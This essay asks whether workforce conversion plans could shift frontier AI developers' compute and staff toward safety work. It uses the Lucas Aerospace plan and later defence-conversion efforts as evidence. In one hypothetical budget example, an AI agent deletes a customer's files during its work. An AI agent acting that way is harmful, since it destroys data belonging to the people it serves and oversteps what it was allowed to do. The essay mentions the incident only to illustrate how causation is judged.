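# Can workforce-initiated conversion plans redirect the priorities of frontier AI developers?

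## What a workforce conversion plan is, and what it would have to change at an AI developer

A workforce conversion plan is a proposal by a firm's employees to move its existing staff, skills and equipment from one kind of work to another. Managers and governments also write conversion plans, most often to move weapons factories or laboratories to civilian work (defence conversion). The best-known workforce plan was published in 1976 by shop stewards (workplace representatives elected by union members) at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft components.

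Many of the people who build models at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now say publicly that their industry is moving too fast or soon will be. This makes it a practical question whether such a plan could work at one of these companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on the speed of automated AI research. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of AI development so that safeguards can keep up.

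The July statement expresses worry about speed, but it isn't a conversion plan because it names no team, budget or model that should change. To make it one, employees would have to specify which people and chips should be reassigned and what they should do instead, then get someone with authority to agree.

### Four things employees can do

The Lucas stewards drafted a plan that set out what the firm could make instead, using the people and machines it already had. A petition, by contrast, asks someone with authority to act and usually leaves the details to them. *Pacing the Frontier* is a mild petition. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, and it does not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

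Refusal means declining a particular kind of work while staying in the job or the profession. It becomes a refusal movement when scientists or engineers organise a pledge to decline that work. In the mid-1980s, for instance, thousands of American scientists pledged to take no money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's missile-defence programme. Leaving goes further, since the employee withdraws all of their labour. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a long public post saying that neither company was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

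Employees often combine a conversion plan with refusing work or resigning. The plan is the most informative of these about what the firm should do, but it gives employees almost no leverage, meaning the ability to credibly threaten harm to a firm that rejects their demands. Resigning does harm the firm, but it doesn't change the budget, and the firm can hire someone else to do the same job. Backing a plan with a credible threat to refuse work gives the firm both a specific proposal and a reason to accept it.

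Staff and management are also less distinct at AI companies than those terms suggest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Pachocki both signed *Pacing the Frontier*. A document that executives sign may still have started with the workforce, but it provides little evidence of what employees can win from executives who disagree with them.

### What the firm has to divide up

Compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models, is the largest expense. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on compute for research and development, $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. The figures are based on press reports of the company's finances, and Epoch calls them somewhat speculative. If they are right, a plan to move a tenth of Anthropic's research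 compute to safety work would have redirected about $410 million, or a little over 4 percent of the year's spending.

Chips are easier to convert than machine tools. The same chips can serve customers at one hour and train a model at another, and Anthropic schedules its training around peak hours to reduce costs, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). A conversion plan at an AI developer would therefore need little retooling, but somebody would have to give up chip-hours that they already have a use for. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving its users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so a safety team asking for more would compete with product managers as well as other researchers.

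In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs behind released models. The rest went to other work, including trial runs at various scales, synthetic data and basic research. A conversion plan aimed only at the next flagship model would therefore miss about nine-tenths of the research compute budget. Denain and Wu also note that companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute, so a promised share of compute would be hard for anyone outside the firm to check, and probably for many people inside it.

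Researchers' time is also scarce, and a company can rent more chips faster than it can train more specialists. In March 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson guessed in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. The guess was based on a rough estimate of staffing, so it is better evidence of roughly how many people do this work than of whether that number is changing.

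A conversion plan could also try to change decisions about whether to release a model, when, and to whom. The company does not always have the final say in these decisions. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 because of government officials' findings, as Nolan reported.

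A conversion plan might also have to change product lines. OpenAI has abandoned video generation and is building a "superapp" that combines coding, chat and browsing. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman attributes the shift to the company's belief that its core language models are the right technology to bet on. This is a conversion of sorts, initiated by management. It suggests that AI developers can change direction when their leaders want to, so it matters who those leaders are.

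Few people hold power at a frontier AI developer. Palazzolo's organisation chart *OpenAI* (July 2026) shows just over 30 people with power at a company of roughly 4,500. The chief executive and the heads of research and product ordinarily decide how to divide compute and staff, and a board of directors can replace the chief executive. At Anthropic, an outside trust generally elects a majority of the board, while the co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters once the company sells shares to the public. Other employees will get a class of share that carries votes only on "certain limited matters", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed for that sale. Google DeepMind's parent company owns the chips and decides how many the lab gets.

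Even a sympathetic chief executive has limited room to change a developer's priorities. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for future compute at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic needs revenue from customers to meet those commitments. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) also reads the filing as making the automation of AI research the core of the business plan and ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. If he is right, a plan to shift compute away from that automation would contradict what the company is telling investors, and its drafters can expect resistance from well above their own managers.

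### What counts as safety work

Safety work means research, testing, monitoring and security intended to keep AI systems under control and prevent serious harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which an expert panel grades AI companies, covers a similar range of work. It gave Anthropic the best marks partly for transparency about risk assessment, a comparatively well-developed safety framework (a company's written rules for handling dangerous capabilities) and substantial investment in technical safety research.

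The boundary between safety and capability research is unclear, and a firm under pressure has a strong incentive to exploit that. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully may reduce the chance of a disaster, but it also makes the model easier to sell. Nolan reported that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to adhere better to users' intentions most of the time. On that view, almost any research could count as safety research.

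Counting publications does not solve the problem, because a title does not show how many people or chips the work took. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an analysis from January 2026, used a Google language model to classify the companies' research outputs by title as safety, capabilities or something else. It warns against comparing DeepMind directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, since listing a paper in an index is different from putting a blog post on the company's front page.

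A stricter rule is to look at what work people and machines have stopped doing. A firm has moved resources to safety work if forty engineers stop working on faster training and start testing models for sabotage, but not if they keep doing their old tasks under a new team name.

### A scale of outcomes

Employees who press a firm to change direction can get anything from a polite meeting to a new budget, and accounts of such campaigns tend to call all of these results successes. The following scale distinguishes between them.

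| Outcome | What the firm does | What it could look like at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| A hearing | Managers consider the proposal and answer it | The head of research meets the drafters and replies in writing |
| A concession in words | The firm adopts a promise, principle or policy | A public pledge to give safety work a fixed share of compute |
| Restraint | The firm stops, delays or declines something | A release slips by two months while testers finish |
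| Reallocation | Money, staff or compute move to the work employees asked for | A monitoring team gets chips that a training team had been using |
| Reallocation that lasts | The move outlives later budgets and the pressure that produced it | The monitoring team keeps its chips through the next big training run |

The order reflects how close each change comes to conversion, not how much it benefits the world. Cancelling one dangerous system could easily do more good than a permanent but tiny monitoring budget. Restraint also doesn't automatically lead to reallocation. When a company halts a training run, the chips are free within hours, and without a plan for them they will probably go to the next training run.

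Developers can abandon both their stated commitments and their restraint over time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). A fair test of whether reallocation has lasted is to check again after at least one more budget round, preferably one in which the firm was short of compute.

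### Would the firm have done it anyway?

An outcome on this scale counts as the employees' doing only if the firm would have acted differently without them, which includes acting later or doing less. Nobody can observe what the firm would have done if the employees had kept quiet, so the judgement has to rest on four kinds of indirect evidence.

Timing is the easiest evidence of influence to get, but also the weakest. A change made before the workers' demand cannot be a response to it, unless managers saw the demand coming. A change made afterwards might have happened anyway, especially in an industry where alarming events occur most months. Managers' stated reasons add a little evidence, but managers who want to keep their researchers may give them too much credit, and those who fear encouraging another campaign may give them none.

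Internal records are much better evidence, particularly successive budget drafts, minutes and executives' messages that predate the public argument, because they show what the firm meant to do before it came under pressure. Outsiders seldom see these records unless a lawsuit or leak makes them public, so the best evidence is usually missing for recent events at AI companies.

Other explanations remain, such as a customer's demand, a competitor's move, an accident, a shortage of money or a government order. If staff had campaigned for slower releases in the summer of 2026, they would have seen several releases slow down, but export controls would have been enough to explain it.

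The test can also understate employees' influence. A firm that expects its best engineers to walk out over a project may never propose it, leaving no petition or dispute as evidence.

A hypothetical AI developer gives 3 percent of its research compute to monitoring its AI agents. In March, 300 researchers submit a plan to raise the share to 10 percent. In June, management raises it to 8 percent, and the chief executive thanks the researchers in a memo to all staff. Judging by the timing and stated reasons, the employees' plan appears to have caused the increase of five percentage points.

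Then a budget draft from February turns up. It already puts the share at 6 percent, because a bank had made better monitoring a condition of a large contract, so three of the five points would have come without the plan. The other two could be a response to an accident in April, when an agent deleted a customer's files. But in the minutes of the May budget meeting, the finance director says that 6 percent is enough to deal with the accident, and the head of research answers that a dozen of the plan's drafters will resign if the share stays there. The meeting settles on 8 percent. The employees can reasonably claim two of the seven points they asked for. By the following January, a new model is due, several of the drafters have left, and the share is back at 6 percent, where the bank's contract keeps it. On the scale, the plan achieved reallocation, which lasted about half a year.

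## The Lucas Aerospace plan: how it was drafted and why management refused it

Lucas Aerospace made fuel systems, electrical equipment and other components for aircraft, and about half of its output went to military customers. It was part of Lucas Industries, an engineering group with about 80,000 employees. The aerospace business had grown in the 1960s by taking over smaller firms with the help of government grants, which left it with factories scattered across Britain. By the early 1970s its managers wanted fewer factories and employees.

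Accounts of the plan give the workforce as 13,000, 17,000 or 18,000, mostly because they refer to different years. *Alternative plans and revolutionary strategy* (Albury, 1979) gives 18,500 for 1970, 13,000 for 1975 and 11,500 for 1979. So about 13,000 people worked at Lucas Aerospace when the stewards wrote and published their plan, and the larger figures describe the firm before the cuts that provoked the plan. *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry* (McLoughlin, 2017), a study of the surviving letters and government files, cites the company's official history, which says the workforce in the aircraft factories fell from 18,000 to 15,000 after Rolls-Royce, a major customer, went bankrupt in 1971.

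### The Combine

Lucas managers bargained with each union separately at each site, which let them play one group off against another. In 1969 shop stewards from different unions and sites began to meet as a combine committee, so that managers would have to deal with the whole workforce at once. The Combine, as its members called it, had no standing in the unions' rules. Ernie Scarbrow was its secretary, and Mike Cooley, a design engineer, became its best-known spokesman.

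The Combine's authority came from winning disputes. In 1972 workers at Burnley, the company's largest site, held out for thirteen weeks over pay. The Combine collected money for them at other plants and timed short stoppages to cost the company as much as possible. The workers won a rise 167 percent larger than the one union officials had negotiated nationally, according to Doyle's *1976: The fight for useful work at Lucas Aerospace* (2006).

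Redundancies (layoffs) were harder to fight, because a strike hurts an employer that needs the work, and Lucas wanted to stop paying for some of it. After Rolls-Royce failed, 2,000 Lucas workers in Birmingham, Liverpool and Wolverhampton lost their jobs almost overnight. The stewards also supported cuts in military spending, as nearly all of their unions did, so they could hardly campaign for more weapons orders to protect jobs and needed other products for their members to make.

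### From Benn's office to the questionnaire

On 11 November 1974 more than thirty Combine delegates met Tony Benn, the industry secretary in the new Labour government. Brian Salisbury, a former member of the Combine, recalls in MayDay Rooms' *Lucas Plan* that they wanted Benn to include Lucas Aerospace in the planned nationalisation of the aircraft industry. Benn told them he didn't have the power to do that and suggested they draw up their own corporate strategy.

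McLoughlin dates the Combine's first drafts to 1972 and 1973, which suggests that Benn did not originate the plan. His encouragement still mattered because the stewards hoped that a government that had a plan might get managers to negotiate.

Scarbrow began by writing to 180 universities, unions, institutions and experts to ask what Lucas might make. Only three answered, as Smith recounts in *Socially Useful Production* (2014). Dave Elliott of the Open University suggested renewable energy and energy-saving products. Meredith Thring of Queen Mary College suggested machines that let people work at a distance, and Richard Fletcher of North East London Polytechnic suggested a bus that could also run on rails. All of these ideas went into the plan.

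The stewards then took a questionnaire to their own members across the sites, which prompted them to discuss each plant's machines, skills and way of organising work. Suggested products had to meet a social need and suit the existing skills and equipment. The Combine also asked how workers would make them, because it did not want new products to turn skilled jobs into routine ones.

Lucas was an unusually good place for workers to draft a conversion plan. About 2,200 of its 13,000 employees were engineers, designers or draughtsmen, and research and development took up a third of turnover. Skilled manual workers were used to working on new products with design engineers. Workers on a car assembly line would have had much less expertise and experience to draw on.

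Accounts differ on how far the rest of the workforce took part. Doyle writes that everyone from engineers to secretaries helped to draw up the plan, while Albury says that manual and clerical workers had almost nothing to do with it. A man who had worked at Lucas from 1959 to 1990 commented under Doyle's article that nobody had properly explained the scheme on the shop floor, and that skilled men dominated the stewards' committee and ignored the lower paid. One anonymous recollection from decades later is weak evidence, but it agrees with Albury, who was writing at the time, and 150 product ideas could easily have come from a few hundred people.

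### What the plan proposed

The Combine sorted those ideas into six groups: medical equipment, transport, braking systems, energy conservation, undersea work and remotely controlled machines. It developed about twelve of the ideas in detail. The full plan filled six volumes of roughly 200 pages each, with market analyses, training proposals and a scheme for mixed teams of designers and shop-floor workers. A 53-page summary also circulated.

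The plan's stated purpose was more cautious than its later reputation suggests. In its *Corporate Plan* (1976), the Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Stewards Committee proposed products for the workers it represented to make "in the event of further cut backs in the aerospace industry", and wanted some of those products to be useful to the community at large. Lucas could have accepted much of this while still making parts for fighter aircraft. But the stewards also wrote that they meant to question what they worked on and how, and managers regarded those decisions as their own.

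Fletcher's road-rail bus is the best documented of the products. It was a light vehicle on pneumatic tyres, designed to run mostly on rails but able to leave them and continue by road. It was meant to keep public transport going where rail services were closing, and to help both rich and poor countries get more use out of the roads and tracks they already had. Its supporters expected it to be cheaper and safer than existing services.

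Lucas employees started work on a prototype bus with "borrowed" company time and equipment. In October 1977 the Combine used money from a charitable foundation to set up a research centre at Fletcher's polytechnic, where work on the bus continued. Once it could be driven, the stewards toured the country in it with other prototypes on board, and invited people at factories and shopping centres to suggest products of their own.

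The bus was good publicity, but no British manufacturer took it up. Smith points to the liberalisation of the transport market, which was cutting the direct links between manufacturers and public operators. Moving from prototype to production also takes far more capital than a polytechnic has. Railway maintenance crews now use similar vehicles, and a Japanese railway tested a road-rail bus in 2008, which suggests that the engineering was sound but the market was small.

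In the 1970s, an apprentice at Lucas designed the Hobcart, a small vehicle to help children with spina bifida, a birth defect of the spine, move about. The company refused to develop it on the grounds that it did not fit the product range. That was a fair description, and cost was probably a problem too, since a firm with an aerospace company's overheads would have struggled to make a child's cart at a price that families or hospitals could pay.

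Neither argument is as strong against kidney dialysis machines, which Lucas was already making at one of its sites. The stewards proposed to raise production by 40 percent and look into a portable model. They thought it scandalous that patients were dying for lack of a machine while the people who could build it faced redundancy. Managers rejected this proposal along with all the others. Patients did need more machines, but Lucas would have received orders for them only if hospitals had the money to buy them.

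The plan also included heat pumps for new housing. In a heat pump, a fluid absorbs heat as it evaporates outdoors and releases it as it condenses indoors, so the building gets more heat than the energy the pump uses. Salisbury notes that many of the plan's products are now mainstream. This shows that the stewards' technical judgement was sound, but not that Lucas could have made money from heat pumps in 1976. Smith (2026) writes in *Looking forwards to the Lucas Plan* that governments and businesses took many years, under continued public pressure, to invest in the greener technologies the plan had called for.

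### Management's reply

The stewards launched the plan in January 1976 at a crowded press conference above a Fleet Street pub. The Financial Times called it one of the most radical alternative plans workers had ever drawn up for their company. Many stewards expected hard bargaining to follow, and at least one thought the company would welcome the plan as constructive trade unionism.

Managers answered about three months later. They wrote that the government's defence cuts had not greatly affected Lucas Aerospace. They also rejected the idea that the firm's existing products lacked social value, arguing that civil aircraft served business and pleasure and that the country needed military aircraft for its defence. They proposed to discuss the matter through "the local consultative machinery", which meant the recognised unions at each site.

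The stewards had blamed the threat to their jobs partly on shrinking military budgets, and the managers had some grounds for disagreeing. The government planned in its review to cut about 10,000 aerospace jobs over five years, only 4 percent of the industry's total, and Lucas expected military orders to bring in about £200 million over the next decade. Jobs continued to disappear after 1976, but much of the later loss came from the company's own decision to close and merge factories.

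The reference to local machinery was probably the most damaging part of the reply. Stewards had created the Combine to stop managers dealing with them site by site, and the company was now proposing to handle a company-wide plan the same way. In October 1976 Scarbrow complained to the government that Lucas would not meet the Combine and was giving each site small, disconnected pieces of information. When he asked the company for people and materials to develop the proposals, it told him to use the unions' resources.

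In December the personnel manager wrote that Lucas would make no arrangement that might undermine its existing procedures with the unions. Scarbrow replied that this reversed five years of custom, in which managers had been willing to deal with the Combine. Albury adds that the company tried to set up a rival combine committee and negotiate with that instead.

### The unions and the ministers

The Trades Union Congress, the national federation of British unions, was encouraging at first. In November 1976 David Lea, head of its economic department, advised the Combine to approach the company again and point out that workers had an interest in planning its future. One of the unions at Lucas then complained that advising an unofficial body in this way interfered with the official movement. Lea apologised, and the Congress seems to have taken no further part.

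That left the Confederation of Shipbuilding and Engineering Unions, which spoke for the industry's unions in dealings with employers and ministers. In April 1978 it turned down the Combine's request for recognition because the Confederation's constitution did not provide for combine committees. Ken Gill, the leader of the technical union that many supporters of workers' plans belonged to, said that the plan was not official policy and that union time and money should not go into it.

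These officials were protecting their own positions, but they also had a reasonable case. A body that isn't bound by any union's rules can commit members to things they never voted on, and an employer free to choose which committee to deal with will choose the weakest. The Confederation was also trying to save jobs at Lucas, but by pressing for new aircraft orders and factories rather than new products.

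By the time the plan came out, Benn had moved to the Department of Energy. His successor as industry secretary, Eric Varley, left the Combine's letters to two junior ministers, Gerald Kaufman and Les Huckfield, who told the Combine to work through the recognised unions. In May 1978 Kaufman told Parliament that ministers had "consistently welcomed" the stewards' initiative, according to Hansard (1978). When MPs asked him the same day why his department would not meet the Combine, he said he had met some of its members in a delegation brought by an MP.

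Managers and ministers both referred the stewards to the unions, but the unions' confederation would not recognise the stewards.

Huckfield gave his reasons in a paper for a Labour Party study group in May 1977. He called the plan a worthwhile initiative but estimated that a large move from military to civil production would take about five years. He argued that Lucas would have to win new markets through years of heavy investment, and that any jobs it created should not come at the expense of workers at firms already in those markets. He also worried about Britain's arms exports, then worth about £850 million a year. His point about other firms' workers was a good one, and the stewards had no easy answer to it unless the government would buy more of the products in total.

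### The closures and the 1979 settlement

By the spring of 1978 Lucas was planning to close plants in Liverpool, Bradford and Shipley. Albury puts the threatened losses on Merseyside, the area around Liverpool, at 2,000 jobs. The Combine's alternative plan for the threatened workers got a lot of publicity. The Confederation set up a working group, which included some Combine members, to visit the threatened sites and look for other work. In July the Labour MP Jeff Rooker congratulated the workers on a "breakthrough" the week before in talks with the company about the corporate plan (Hansard 1978).

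Ministers had made a more important decision the month before, in June 1978, when the Department of Industry agreed to give Lucas Aerospace £8 million towards the reorganisation that the Combine was trying to stop. A minister later confirmed in Hansard (1979) that the £8 million was for a reorganisation that included the closures, along with new plants at Bradford and Liverpool.

On 12 February 1979 Bob Cryer, a Labour MP whose constituency was next to the Bradford plant, finally secured a Commons debate on the plan. He called the stewards' work a moral crusade, in Hansard's *Lucas Aerospace* (1979). Two days later the company reached an agreement with the Department of Industry. Its main terms, according to Hansard (1979), were these:

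- Lucas would go ahead with new factories at Huyton, near Liverpool, and at Bradford, and the old factories would close on the company's timetable.
- The Huyton factory would employ 800 people instead of 500.
- There would be no compulsory redundancies at Bradford as a result of the reorganisation, and none in Liverpool for two years.
- A joint group would include a company chairman, an independent consultant, a government representative and two Lucas shop stewards, whom the Confederation would nominate.

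The last term gave stewards a place in the talks but did not recognise the Combine. Three months later the Conservatives won the general election, and in July the new government told Parliament that it would do nothing to prevent the closures.

The Combine was by then exhausted, and the new government's hostility to unions made managers bolder. Smith writes that Lucas effectively sacked Cooley in 1981. Cooley won an international prize that year for his work on socially useful production, gave the money to the Combine, and went to work for the Greater London Council's enterprise board. Doyle writes that other leading members also suffered reprisals when Lucas cut jobs.

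### Where the result falls on the scale

The plan got a late and poor hearing. Cryer told the Commons that it had taken the stewards three years to get a meeting with management about it. At one point managers agreed to discuss it with the Combine's representatives in a television studio.

Lucas also held back somewhat on job cuts, but not on weapons work. The promise on redundancies meant less than it appears to, because Lucas seldom used compulsory redundancy anyway and preferred to pay people to leave. The 300 extra jobs at Huyton did improve on the company's first offer. But according to Albury, 1,500 of the 2,000 threatened jobs on Merseyside were still lost, and government investment, not alternative production, saved the rest.

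Without the records of the talks, it's hard to say how much of this the Combine caused. The Confederation told its members in June 1978 that its own representations had influenced the decision to build at Huyton. Scarbrow suspected favouritism, since Huyton was the constituency of Harold Wilson, the former Labour prime minister. The extra 300 jobs came after months of campaigning by the Combine and its allies in Parliament, and ministers who had just promised Lucas £8 million could ask for something in return. Most likely, the campaign made the closures embarrassing, and ministers used the promised money to negotiate over them.

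The stewards' plan failed to change what Lucas made. The company does not appear to have moved any significant money, staff or machinery to the products in the plan. Doyle mentions local victories in which industrial action forced the company to adopt parts of it, but he names no plant or product. The finished prototypes owed more to borrowed time and the polytechnics than to anything the company agreed to.

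### Why it failed

Elliott, who had answered Scarbrow's letter and later wrote the standard history of the plan with Hilary Wainwright, still thinks the main issue was control. In Renew Extra Weekly's *The Lucas Plan 50 years on* (2026), he writes that the company would not "yield the right to manage". Management's behaviour supports him. A firm that objected only to the products could have refused to recognise the Combine and still adopted two or three of its cheaper ideas. Lucas did not even expand production of the dialysis machines it already made, and it put more effort into the question of who was entitled to talk to it than into whether the products would sell.

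Managers also had ordinary commercial reasons to reject the plan. Grahame Thompson, who reviewed Wainwright and Elliott's book for Marxism Today in 1983, argued that the plan covered too many products and that a working prototype was no evidence of a viable business. McLoughlin largely agrees, and adds that the stewards underestimated how successful Lucas was as a military contractor. Brian Padgett, who later ran a service that matched designs to manufacturers, made a similar point to Smith, saying that the ideas were useful but too varied for a single company with clearly defined markets.

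The stewards replied that the government already paid for much of what Lucas made and could pay for something else. Elliott describes the plan's basic funding idea as a shift of public money from military equipment to goods for schools, hospitals and housing. If he is right, the weak market was largely a political decision. Hospitals would have bought more dialysis machines if ministers had given them the money, and these were the same ministers who kept referring the Combine to the unions.

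The government deserves more blame than the word "passive" implies, because it was a major source of the company's income and was paying for the reorganisation. The February 1979 agreement shows that ministers could get concessions from Lucas when they asked. They asked for jobs, but there is no sign that they made the £8 million conditional on any product from the plan. Wainwright and Elliott were bitter about Labour's conduct, and on this evidence they had good reason to be.

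McLoughlin gives more weight to the unions and calls the Confederation the ultimate obstacle, which seems too strong. Lucas rejected the plan in the spring of 1976, two years before the Confederation refused to recognise the Combine, and nothing suggests that managers would have built heat pumps if the official unions had made the request. The rivalry did give the company and the government a respectable reason not to deal with the stewards, and it took up a great deal of the stewards' time.

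Critics on the left thought that the stewards had given up industrial action, their only real source of power. Doyle argues that industrial action had built the Combine, and that after 1976 its leaders lobbied MPs and union officials instead, while their newsletter became irregular and then stopped. Albury goes further, writing that a workforce too weak to win a good wage rise was hardly going to win control over production, and that the plan probably distracted it from building the strength to do either.

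There is some evidence that strikes, or the threat of them, still worked. When Lucas threatened to sack 480 workers in 1975, the Combine threatened industrial action and the company agreed to a joint working party. The company still had something to lose in 1976, when Phillips reported in *Uneasy Peace at Lucas* that managers' handling of the plan could endanger the coming pay talks.

But Lucas had much less to lose at the plants it wanted to close. Earlier in 1975 managers had asked for 45 volunteers for redundancy at Marston Green. The Combine launched a small alternative plan for the site, but 37 people took the redundancy pay at once. A strike in Liverpool would have stopped work that Lucas was already trying to get rid of. To put much pressure on the company, workers at busy plants such as Burnley would have had to give up wages to save jobs elsewhere, and for products that many of them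 had apparently never discussed.

Albury's claim that the plan weakened the Combine is harder to accept. He shows that the Combine became less militant after the plan, but it had also lost more than a quarter of its potential members in the five years before publication, which would weaken any union body. His complaint about who wrote the plan is more persuasive, because manual and clerical workers would have had little reason to strike for it if they had little part in writing it.

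The stewards' weak leverage explains more of the outcome than anything else. Managers wanted to keep control and had military orders that they preferred to the stewards' products, and either was reason enough to refuse. They could refuse with few consequences because the workers most committed to the plan were the ones Lucas could most easily do without, and because the government chose not to penalize the company, though it could have. Most researchers at AI developers have more leverage than the stewards had, as long as their employers struggle to hire enough of them.

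### Fifty years on

A conference in Manchester marked the plan's anniversary on 21 November 2026. The event announcement, INDEP's *Lucas Plan 50th Anniversary Celebration* (2026), names Salisbury and Phil Asquith as the Combine's surviving active members. The programme included a workshop on AI and sessions on defence conversion and climate change.

The anniversary writers acknowledge that the plan did not succeed. Dave King, one of the organisers, counts it among the British left's "many glorious defeats" in *This could be our moment!* (2026), and wants to use it to start a national network for socially useful production. Smith argues that although the plan failed in its immediate aims, it matters for the alliances it built between trade unionists, peace campaigners and environmentalists, and for the similar plans that workers drew up at other firms. In his earlier history he blamed the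 defeat of that wider movement on the rise of Margaret Thatcher's free-market politics. This explanation is convincing for the movement, but Lucas had rejected the plan three years before Thatcher took office.

Smith also writes that the workers knew neither managers nor governments would give way without concerted pressure. The Combine's leaders probably did know this, but the steward who expected the company to welcome the plan did not, and Doyle says the flat refusal surprised most of the others. A committee that expects to be refused has a reason to prepare its next move before it publishes, but the Combine seems to have worked out much of its campaign afterwards.

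Elliott notes that in the mid-1970s a Labour government was trying to spend less on defence and the public sector made up nearly half of the economy, so the stewards could at least point to a budget that was supposed to shrink and to public bodies that might buy their products. Britain now has a much smaller public sector and a government that is raising military spending. Laura Flanders's programme *The Lucas Plan at 50* (2025) presents rising military spending across NATO as the reason to revive the idea, because governments often defend military budgets by the jobs they create. Workers who drew up a Lucas plan today would have a stronger argument that public money could go elsewhere, but they would find fewer ministers who wanted to move it.

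## Other conversion plans and the need for a paying customer

The strongest commercial objection to the Lucas plan was that nobody had agreed to buy most of the products in it. Employees at other firms drafted conversion plans over the next fifty years, and most of those plans also lacked committed buyers. Governments have also converted weapons sites by order. The best-known of these sites is Fort Detrick in Maryland, where the government kept paying for the work after the conversion.

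### What a weapons plant lacks

Weapons plants have an unusually forgiving customer in the government. Voss (1989), in *Reduction in Armaments Production*, a study of West German shipyards for the International Labour Organization, explains that the government is the only buyer apart from exports and usually pays for much of the research. It cares more about performance than price. Most contracts are cost-plus, meaning it covers the firm's costs and adds a profit.

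Suppose a contract pays costs plus 8 percent. A plant that spends £100 million receives £108 million, and one that lets its costs rise to £120 million receives £129.6 million. If the first plant then does a similar civilian job for £90 million, the price its competitors charge, and still spends £100 million, it loses £10 million.

After the Cold War, the shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness in north-west England, which builds Britain's nuclear submarines, had to look for other work. In The Independent's *The toughest job in town*, its chief executive, Noel Davies, describes winning a contract for oil-platform equipment and then finding that it would cost twice as much to build as managers had thought. His welders knew the Ministry of Defence's rules, and he wasn't sure how to get them to weld to another customer's standard. He had also talked to Japanese companies about making pumps and engines,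 but often found that "we can make 'em but we can't sell 'em".

A converting plant also needs funding until its new products pay off. Voss found that new engineering products took seven years on average to do so, and the shipyards he studied benefited from the support of a rich parent company or a state government. Most of their equipment was useful only for building ships, and managers often found it simpler to build a new factory on vacant land nearby. Engineers and technicians adapted fairly easily, but unskilled workers tended to lose their jobs. Employees who plan to keep a whole workforce and its machines together are therefore attempting the hardest kind of conversion.

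### Melman's case for planning, and the case against it

Seymour Melman, a professor of industrial engineering at Columbia University, was the best-known American advocate of planned conversion. In books such as *The Permanent War Economy* (1974), he argued that firms on cost-plus contracts earn more when their costs rise, so they have no reason to control them, and after a few decades their managers and engineers no longer know how. Converting a plant would require retraining these people and developing a new product, both of which take years. Melman thought no firm would begin this work while weapons orders kept coming, so he concluded that the law would have to make firms prepare in advance.

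Melman proposed that every large defence plant have an alternative-use committee, including both employees and managers, to plan civilian work before the contracts ended. Ted Weiss, a congressman from New York, repeatedly introduced a bill containing the idea from the late 1970s, but Congress never passed it. Melman also wanted the government to buy fewer weapons and spend the savings on railways and other public works, so he recognised that converted plants would need customers.

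Norman Augustine, who ran the weapons maker Lockheed Martin, said in 1995 that defence firms' moves into civilian production had "a record unblemished by success". He was joking, but there is a serious argument that a weapons plant is the wrong place to start making civilian goods. If a government wants wind turbines, it can buy them from a company that already makes them cheaply, and weapons workers can take jobs there. Converting the plant would cost more and might take work away from employees of other firms, as a British minister had pointed out about the Lucas plan.

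Some supporters of disarmament accept much of this. Steven Schofield worked for a group that tried to convert the Barrow yard in the 1980s. In *Peaceful alternatives to the military industrial complex* (2025), he argues that the few sites that now build Britain's submarines and fighters have become too specialised to convert. Their most difficult skill is making reactors, electronics and weapons work together in battle, and no civilian product needs anything so complex. He would close the sites and put public money into new civilian factories.

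Pace (2019) argues in *Defence diversification* that Augustine was wrong. He reviewed programmes in Estonia, Germany, Italy, South Africa and the United States for a British charity and found that they had succeeded to varying degrees. But all of them involved substantial short-term job losses, and he recommends at least three to five years of planning.

Voss's evidence shows a similarly modest success. The shipyards that began to diversify early did considerably better than those that waited, yet work other than shipbuilding reached only about 10 percent of the yards' output. Melman was probably right about starting early, but his committees could not have supplied the buyers. For those, he depended on Congress to change its spending.

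### Plans that employees drafted after Lucas

| Workforce | Date | Proposal | Who could say yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrow shipyard | 1985–87 | Marine technology, including wind and wave power | The government and the yard's owners | The yard went on building Trident submarines |
| West German arms firms | 1981 to late 1980s | Energy-saving and other civilian products | Company managers | Very few concessions, and perhaps some influence at one yard |
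| US defence plants | 1980s | Civilian ships and electronics | Company managers | Refusals, job cuts and a closure |
| GKN, Florence | 2021–26 | Solar panels and cargo bicycles | The site's owner and investors | The occupation ended without a converted factory |
| Rolls-Royce, Barnoldswick | 2020–21 | Keeping the plant open, partly for low-carbon work | Company managers | A ten-year guarantee and a promised training centre |

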